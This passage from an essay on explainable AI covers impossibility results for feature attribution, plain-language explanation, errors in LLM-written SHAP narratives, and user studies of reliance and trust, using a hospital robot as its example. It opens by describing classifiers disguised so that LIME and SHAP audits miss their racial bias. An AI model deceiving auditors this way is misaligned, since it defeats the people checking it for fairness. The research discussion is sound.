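The disguised classifiers that fooled LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the openly biased models, and those that fooled SHAP made the same decisions in 75% to 91% of cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but an auditor can more simply detect a model that decides by race alone from a table of its real decisions, without any explanation method. Subtler discrimination would be harder to find this way.

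Popoola and Sheppard argue that post hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. This seems right for methods that only query the model, because many different models could give the same finite set of answers. Evidence of unfairness is easier to obtain. If two real applicants differ only in race and the same model gives them different decisions, the model uses race.

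### What attributions can't reveal

Even when the developer is honest, some attribution methods cannot answer certain questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

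Suppose the robot measures how far its battery has drained, from 0 (full) to 1 (empty), and today the value is 0.8. In one policy, the battery adds 3 points to the score per unit of drain, or 2.4 today. In another, its contribution rises by 5 points per unit until drain reaches 0.6, then falls from 3 by 3 points per unit, so it is also 2.4 today. If the rest of each policy only adds separate terms for rain and parcel, every complete and linear method with a full battery as the baseline attributes 2.4 to the battery in both. But if the battery drains a little further, the score rises under the first policy and falls under the second, so a developer can't predict the direction of the change from the attribution.

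The theorem extends this to a very wide range of models. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has one kind of behaviour near a case or another, such as a rising or a falling score. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity and sensitivity are the guaranteed chances of a correct answer for models of the first and the second kind. A coin toss gives 0.5 for both. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time for falling scores can guarantee no more than 10% for rising ones. So no rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

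The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around its actual value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range in question. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends further away, which the proof uses to make the attributions equal. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. The robot's original policy doesn't meet the first, because its inputs can only be 0 or 1.

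The theorem is about guarantees for every possible model, but trained networks might behave better than it allows for. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's explanations to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images.

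The theorem doesn't rule out every use of these methods. Attributions still describe linear models correctly, and gradients still give the right answer for very small changes. SHAP is still a valid way to divide the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the inputs. Most importantly, developers can run the model on many changed inputs and see how its output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that react to a 5% change in ten pixels, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change faster than a known rate.

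*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every input in order) at once, because equally good models can rely on different inputs. The core of the proof is four lines long, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it.

The solar-powered robot's battery is low exactly when it rains, so a policy that uses only the rain and the parcel could choose the same route on every real trip as one that uses only the battery and the parcel. A faithful ranking puts rain above the battery for the first policy and below it for the second. A hospital that retrains such a robot should therefore expect the explanations to change even if the routes don't.

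## Putting an explanation into terms a non-expert can use

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still be useless to a non-expert, such as a nurse. "Rain −4, low battery +3, urgent parcel +3" is a correct list of Shapley values, but nobody can understand it without knowing what a baseline is. Somebody has to put such results into ordinary language, and Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer argue that this is possible only to a limited extent.

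### The argument from physics

Emmert-Streib and colleagues start from the best explanations in science. Physicists can use theories such as general relativity to answer every question within the theories' scope, and experiments have tested these theories more strictly than any others. But the theories are written as formulas, which people have to interpret in words as best they can. Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, for example.

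The argument also covers fields where people use AI, such as medicine, industry and human behaviour. These are more complex than physics, so a complete theory of any of them would probably be even harder to put into words than quantum mechanics. If somebody found a perfect theory of cancer, only "theoretical cancer mathematicians" could interpret it, and ordinary doctors would find it as opaque as a black box.

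Real AI systems fall far short of such a theory. They analyse only a sample of data, and many are predictive models, which forecast an outcome without describing what causes it. If doctors couldn't follow even the perfect theory, they can hardly expect a full explanation in plain language from these systems.

Emmert-Streib and colleagues conclude that a system may need no such explanation if its generalisation error (its error on new cases) is acceptably low. They cite nuclear power stations as a precedent, since politicians govern them without understanding the physics. Their summary for a wider audience, *Are AI models explainable in a way that humans can understand them?* (Advanced Science News, 2020), extends the comparison to self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and management decisions.

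### Why one decision is easier to explain than cancer

The argument shows at most that nobody can put a whole theory into plain words, and a person asking about one decision rarely wants the whole theory. Miller found that people mostly want one or two selected causes. Physicists who disagree about quantum mechanics still agree that a neon sign glows because the current gives energy to the neon atoms, which release it as light. Similarly, a doctor who is told that a model flagged a scan because of a shadow on the left lung can use that explanation to examine the shadow.

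A model with low error in testing can also do badly elsewhere, like the classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by their message headers. Even when the measured error rate is correct, a doctor can't tell from it which patients the errors affect.

The nuclear comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion. Politicians can rely on nuclear power stations partly because engineers and inspectors understand them. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. Medicine offers a better precedent. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on AI in healthcare, notes that evidence-based medicine doesn't necessarily require understanding mechanisms. Doctors prescribe lithium, for example, although nobody fully knows how it works. But regulators expect controlled trials of a new drug and keep watching for side effects after approval, which provides far more evidence than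 a low error rate on a test set.

Part of the argument holds despite these objections. Anyone who simplifies an explanation has to decide what to leave out. A predictive model also contains no account of causes, so an explanation can't get one from it, however it is worded.

Emmert-Streib and colleagues' practical advice is also sound and doesn't depend on the physics. They recommend simpler methods such as decision trees wherever these work well enough, which is close to Rudin's position. They also want developers to compare readable and opaque models by risk and usefulness as well as by error, because people can understand such a comparison even when they can't understand the model. A hospital manager might learn that the opaque model finds two more tumours per 1,000 scans but leads to 30 more healthy people having a biopsy.

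### Deciding what to say

A useful test for leaving a fact out of an explanation is whether knowing it would change what the recipient does next, which depends on the recipient. User studies offer some guidance on other choices in simplifying an explanation.

Explanations are shorter when they answer the question the person asked. BDI agents are programs that choose plans from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found that contrastive explanations, which explain why such an agent did one thing rather than another, were significantly shorter. It also cites a study of self-driving vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues, in which people given contrastive explanations understood the vehicle no better than people given ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

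Whether to give a cause or a counterfactual depends on the situation. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) asked people to rate explanations of automated buildings, such as "The meeting room door is locked because it is before 8:30 a.m." People preferred causes when they were short of time and counterfactuals when they wanted to change something. A nurse with a wet parcel may be in both situations, so a message should probably give the cause first and then the counterfactual.

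Routine decisions need less explanation. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse said that assigning a patient to a bed may need less explanation than telling pneumonia from another lung disease. Another nurse thought junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. The robot's choice of route is more like a bed assignment than a diagnosis, so a few sentences should be enough to explain it.

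An explanation can start simple and add detail when somebody asks for it. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that a moderate level of detail helps understanding and that people can benefit from seeing a simple version first. Its findings on interactive explanations are mixed. Still, the software can easily answer follow-up questions such as "What if the battery were full?" by running the policy again.

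Information about an agent's uncertainty is most useful when it concerns something people can check. Telling a nurse that "the battery sensor may be wrong" is more useful than reporting "87% confidence" because the nurse can look at the battery light.

### Three explanations of one trip

The nurse has to deal with this parcel and perhaps send another:

> The robot went through the courtyard, even though its sensor registered the rain, because its battery was low and your parcel was urgent. With a full battery it would have stayed indoors, so it would help to charge it before the next urgent delivery in the rain. If the battery light already shows full, the sensor may be faulty, and it would be best to call a technician.

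This explanation leaves out all the numbers and the fact that rain had the largest attribution of the three inputs. It also omits the other counterfactual, a routine parcel, because the nurse can't make an urgent parcel routine. A nurse who asks "Why not the corridor?" could get that too.

The ward manager has to decide how the ward uses the robot:

> In dry weather the robot always takes the courtyard. In rain it takes it only when the battery is low and the parcel is urgent. On rainy days the robot will stay indoors if its battery is kept charged.

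The explanation leaves out today's trip and doesn't show that some decisions are close. The manager would also want to know how many parcels get wet each month. That number isn't in the policy, so somebody would have to count the trips in the robot's log.

The engineer has to find faults and predict the effect of changes:

The agent takes the courtyard when f = 1 − 4R + 2B + 2U + 2BU is greater than 0, where R = 1 means it is raining. When R, B and U are all 1, f is 3, so the agent takes the courtyard. Resetting only R to 0 raises f by 4, while resetting only B or only U to 0 lowers it by 4, to −1, and changes the route. It is still raining in those last two cases, and raising the constant term by more than 1 would switch both back to the courtyard.

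The engineer could use this message to work out the robot's behaviour in the other two. But it doesn't explain why rain counts 4 rather than 6, or show whether the sensors were right.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

Companies with thousands of decisions to explain can have a language model turn the attributions into prose. The result reads well but can contain factual errors.

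*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) checked narrative explanations against the SHAP values they were supposed to describe. The two smallest models stated the direction of an input's effect correctly only 71% to 76% of the time. In 86% of all direction errors, the text presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them.

Some of these errors arise because the language model relies on what a fact usually implies rather than on the numbers. In a well-known German credit dataset, having no checking account or a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour, although both sound like reasons for refusal. In other cases the model misrepresents facts to fit the result. For a third of the cases in a dataset on student performance, the three largest SHAP values all favoured passing. In these cases, Ministral 14B and the larger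 Mistral Large described favourable facts as risks. The facts that trigger such errors are more common in some social groups, so the smaller models also gave those groups more false reasons.

A language model could make the same mistake with the robot's explanation. Because a low battery sounds like a reason to be careful, the model might write that the robot went out "despite its low battery", when the low battery was why it went out. A nurse who believed the model's version wouldn't think of charging the battery to keep the robot indoors.

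Software can catch this kind of error. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one component writes the text. Another extracts the rank, direction and value of each input from that text, compares them with the SHAP table, and sends any mismatch back for correction. It would flag "Despite its low battery" as an error of direction.

However, the check ranks inputs by the size of their SHAP values regardless of direction, so rain comes first for the robot. It could reject a text that names the low battery as the main reason for going out, even though rain wasn't a reason for going out. It could also accept an invented motive, such as "The robot feared that its battery would not last the corridor." This gets the direction of the battery's effect right, but the policy contains no such forecast. For a system with few inputs, fixed sentence templates like MYCIN's are probably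 safer than a language model.

### Feeling that one has understood

Good wording can make people too confident that they understand something. Psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people felt that they knew how things such as bicycles and zips work, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain the mechanism in detail. The paper reports a similar result for AI from Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt that they understood a model after reading explanations of it but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

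Simple explanations may encourage this illusion because people fill in whatever is missing. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four types of explanation. Participants found some types easy, including lists of important inputs, and understood what was stated but often misread what was left unspecified. Giving more detail didn't solve the problem, since participants found a description of the model's architecture both hard to understand and insufficiently detailed.

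Wrong ideas can then be hard to remove. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, describes "knowledge shields", which are arguments people use to protect an oversimplified belief from evidence against it. These may be one reason Druce and colleagues found users' ideas of an AI so hard to correct.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) proposes correcting such misreadings in conversation. Suppose a nurse reads the message above and concludes that the robot avoids the corridor whenever its battery is low. The software could reveal the misunderstanding by asking the nurse to predict the robot's route in rain, with a low battery and a routine parcel. It could then explain that the robot takes the corridor in that case.

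Some explanations satisfy people without informing them. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts in a study of skin diagnosis found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. "Route chosen according to weather, battery and parcel priority" is just as generic. It applies to every trip the robot makes, even indoor ones, so it doesn't explain why the robot chose a particular route. Developers can detect an empty explanation by asking whether it would fit the opposite decision equally well.

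### What doctors and patients prefer

People's preferences also depend on their role. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) judged explanations of diagnoses in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactuals. This may be because patients, like the people in the automated buildings, want to know what could change. But proxies aren't ill themselves, and their satisfaction doesn't show that they understood the explanations.

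In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's output, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. Developers who write explanations without asking clinicians will therefore probably focus on technical details and say too little about how to use the output.

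*Comparison of SHAP and Clinician Friendly Explanations* tested the effect of wording on 63 surgeons and physicians who order blood products before operations. They accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with an explanation in clinical terms than when it came with SHAP values or no explanation. This is a good reason to use clinical language, but accepting advice, like trusting it, is desirable only when the advice is right.

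The wish for causal explanations is harder to satisfy, because a predictive model doesn't provide them. CHAI gives the example of a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a tool that lists low blood pressure as the leading factor in the warning. This means only that low blood pressure contributed to the model's prediction. A clinician may naturally conclude that sepsis caused the pressure to drop, when a drug could have caused it.

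Counterfactuals can mislead patients in a similar way. "If your blood pressure had been normal, the system would not have raised the alarm" may be true of the model, but it doesn't mean that raising the patient's blood pressure would cure the infection. A safer message would be: "The system counted your low blood pressure as a warning sign. It has no information about the cause, so a doctor needs to find out."

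## Testing whether explanations help people

Even a careful explanation may not improve people's decisions. To find out whether it does, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others, then compare what the two groups decide.

### How to run a fair test

Researchers should compare people who see the system's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. If the comparison group gets no help at all, researchers can't tell whether the prediction or the explanation caused any difference between the groups.

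The test also has to include cases where the system is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot study that used only cases with correct advice, and lists this as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people accept more of it will improve their accuracy, including an explanation that persuades them without helping them judge the advice.

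A system that is much better than people at the task causes a similar problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight experiments in which explanations seemed to help, and in all eight the AI would have done better without the person. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone spotted them 87.0% of the time.

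Finally, researchers should measure decisions and not only ratings. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two measures:

- Agreement with correct advice is the share of cases in which the person chooses the system's answer when it is right.
- Recovery from wrong advice is the share of cases in which the person rejects the system's answer when it is wrong and finds the right one.

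If the system is right in a share p of all cases, then

accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery.

Suppose nurses can overrule the hospital robot's choice between the courtyard and the corridor, and the robot is right on 60 of 100 trips. Nurses who see only the route accept it 60% of the time, whether or not it is right, so they accept 36 right routes and reject 16 wrong ones, for 52 correct decisions. Adding a pleasant message raises acceptance to 80%, again whether or not the route is right, and the nurses make 48 + 8 = 56 correct decisions. Their accuracy has gone up, but they are no better at telling good routes from bad ones, and their recovery, the share of wrong routes they reject, has fallen from 40% to 20%. The message has reduced underreliance (rejecting correct advice) but increased overreliance (accepting wrong advice).

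Agreement also counts cases in which the person would have chosen the same answer anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 studies and describe two stricter measures. Both require people to decide once before seeing the advice and again after. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, counting only cases where the person was wrong at first and the system was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, counting only cases where the person was right at first and the system was wrong.

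For example, suppose a nurse independently picks the same correct route as the robot on 50 trips. On another 10, the nurse first picks a wrong route, then switches to the robot's correct one on 6. Agreement with correct advice is 56 out of 60, or 93%, but relative AI reliance is only 60%. These measures require people to decide before seeing the robot's choice, which can itself reduce overreliance, so the results may look better than they would on a ward where nurses see the choice straight away.

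### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people and an AI that was about as accurate as the people were. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. On every task, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. But explanations added no significant benefit over showing only the AI's confidence. They often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

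Doctors also seem to gain little from heatmaps. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a small benefit.

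Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments that more carefully separate the effect of the AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by working out the missing picture in a grid. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph written by a language model or an occlusion heatmap.

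| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. The explanation also didn't help them catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and had contradicted their first answer, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation.

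The second experiment split 100 students into five groups, each with a different kind of help on ten similar puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students without the AI got 24.6% right, while the four groups with it got between 53.5% and 60.5% and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who read written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer.

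The test across the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055), even though the difference looks large. The comparison is also confounded, because the explanations and the probabilities came from different models, and the researchers picked puzzles for each group separately so that the AI would be right six times out of ten. One group may therefore have had harder puzzles.

In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six of them. This time the written explanations helped a lot.

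| What students saw | Agreement with correct advice | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The accuracy in the last row follows from the other two numbers, since 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5. It is 24 points higher than with the prediction alone, with 16 points coming from better agreement and 8 from better recovery. A message that merely persuaded people would have raised agreement and lowered recovery. This was the only group on the LSAT questions to beat the AI's own 60%, although it still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

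Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a question about written arguments, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. The prompt may also have mattered, because it asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option, so students could weigh the reasons for rival answers. The probabilities were less useful here because the model often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities. But the task, the model and the style of explanation all changed between the experiments, so nobody can say which made the difference.

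The LSAT result should be replicated before anyone builds on it. Each group had only 20 students, all with a background in science or engineering, and no group worked without the AI. The paper also gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, one of which is probably a copying error. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on LSAT questions in a study with far more participants.

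### Working out what an agent is trying to do

Most tests of agent explanations measure whether people understand the agent, not whether they make better decisions about it. Even these tests are uncommon. Only 16 of the 74 papers in one survey of the field included a user study, according to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025).

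In one study, researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Then they showed 100 people situations from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals that agent had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation.

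| Explanation | Correct goal | How well people felt it helped them understand (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The agent's next action, in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA heatmap | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent almost as well from its next action as from the video, but with the next action they barely beat guessing. When they were "very confident" in those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They rated the forecast lowest but scored second-best with it. Most of that lead over guessing came from one goal, losing a life, which people could recognize by the minus sign because only that agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals, people who saw the forecast were right about 30% of the time.

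The SARFA heatmap did worst here, although such heatmaps had helped chess players find strong moves. The two results are compatible because SARFA highlights what matters for the next move, and it may highlight the same part of the maze for an agent that pursues dots as for one that pursues ghosts. The video did best, but the study had no group that just watched the agent continue playing from the same situation. Any clip of the agent might have worked as well, without a search through its training.

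Separate bars for each kind of reward seem to help people judge what an agent prefers. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that the bars helped in both of its test environments, and that adding clips of important situations gave no further improvement overall. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, however, the bars produced a significant improvement only when combined with heatmaps. One likely reason is that the bars show an agent's preferences almost directly, whereas Anderson and colleagues scored people's whole mental model of the agent. They also split their participants into four groups, so the experiment may have missed a small effect of the bars alone.

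### Why more trust is not a benefit in itself

Many studies of explanations measure trust instead of decisions. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This correlation is weak, since explainability statistically accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and 30 of the studies assessed trust through methods such as interviews and observation, which are hard to combine with questionnaire scores.

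By Jacovi and Miller's standard, a good explanation lowers trust in a bad system, so a stronger correlation between explanations and trust would not be a better result. If explanations raise trust in good and bad systems alike, average trust rises, but people are less protected from the bad ones.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured how trust affects decisions. Doctors diagnosed 30 patients with help from a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust in it after each patient. When doctors initially disagreed with the assistant, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Simply raising trust will therefore lead people to reject less correct advice but accept more wrong advice.

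Other ratings are just as hard to interpret. On the LSAT questions, students gave the highest ratings to the explanations that helped most, but the Ms. Pac-Man players' ratings didn't predict their accuracy. Researchers can't know whether ratings reflect how much an explanation helps unless they also measure people's decisions.

### Remedies for overreliance

Srinivasan and Thomason tried adjusting the explanation to how much the person trusted the assistant. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust fell below 5 out of 10, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. They tested this on the doctors and on lay people answering science questions.

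The supporting reasons cut underreliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons cut overreliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Accuracy improved in both situations. Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept the advice also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance. The message was also untrue, since the assistant did no extra thinking.

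The rest of the experiment would also be hard to copy in a hospital. Participants had to report their trust after every case, and the researchers' attempts to infer it from behaviour weren't accurate enough. Participants also learned the right answer each time, while a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, or never find out.

In the main experiments, a program chose the assistant's answers at random with a set accuracy, and a language model had written an argument for each possible answer. The answers didn't come from any reasoning that the explanations could faithfully describe. The explanations helped because they contained useful arguments about the question. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without being faithful to the model, so a successful user study can't replace a test of faithfulness. An auditor looking for discrimination, for instance,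 needs to know what information the model used.

Raees and Papangelis find that remedies have mixed results overall. Making people think before they accept advice had positive effects, as did offering them a second opinion. Explanations that used examples or important inputs had no clear effect on whether people relied on the AI appropriately, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty. But 20 of their 22 studies tested novices, often on tasks in which they had no stake, so professionals may behave differently.

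Another option is to ask people for fewer decisions. Using the answers of the puzzle solvers who saw probabilities, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI's answer had been final whenever its first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, and the person had decided the rest. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% and agreement with correct advice from 75.8% to 95.0%, but recovery would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. These figures are calculated from 20 people's answers, and the approach itself was not tested. It would prevent some human mistakes but also some human corrections. A hospital might accept this trade-off for a robot's route but not for a diagnosis.

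### Explanations that people can check

People check an AI's work when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build, and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got neither. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window.

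The explanations did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI. All three groups relied on 71% to 76% of its correct verdicts and 32% to 39% of its wrong ones. People used the evidence most, saying it had informed 67.8% of their decisions. Nearly two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them.

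The explanations did save some reading. Of the people without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had explanations. Since reliance was about the same, those two groups may have lost little by reading less. However, every group had the documents, so we can't tell from this study how much the documents improved anyone's decisions. Choosing to do more research is also easier than finding the right answer, so these figures aren't comparable with recovery rates.

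Some participants also checked badly. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and several people took statistics as a sign that a source was reputable.

The layout of an explanation affects how easily people can find a mistake in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning written by GPT-5 in six formats and inserted a single error into some of the texts. Three of the formats show the pattern:

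| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the inserted error | Saw an error in a sound text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors. Its plan probably makes it look orderly but also gives the reader two places to search instead of one. The false alarm rates are weaker evidence because each person checked each format only once. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably stand for 2 of 26 answers and 5 of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. The study also used problems that GPT-5 had originally solved correctly in every format, so it measures how well people find a bad step rather than a wrong answer.

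Together, the experiments suggest that explanations improve decisions when people can easily check them against the task. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work by Fok and Weld that reached a similar conclusion, and work by Vasconcelos and colleagues which found that people check only if the effort is small enough. A student can check a reason for an LSAT answer against the text of the question on the screen. A heatmap of a visual puzzle shows which shapes affected the network's answer, but the student still has to solve the puzzle to know whether that answer is right. This is also consistent with the earlier finding that correctable concepts helped people with sparrows but not with fraudulent emails.

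Being able to check an explanation is probably necessary for it to help, but it isn't enough. Bansal and colleagues' participants could check explanations of LSAT questions, yet gained nothing significant from them. People also need a reason to check, and the explanation has to contain something that would look wrong if the answer were wrong.

The message about the low battery meets all these criteria, since the nurse can compare it with the battery light. A hospital could test whether the message helps by simulating a stuck sensor on some trips, showing half the nurses only the route and the other half the message as well, and counting how often each group correctly overrules the robot. The test would need to use the hospital's real robots, because their battery light might get its reading from the same faulty sensor. If it does, the light will match the false explanation, and the nurse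 will let the robot go out into the rain.
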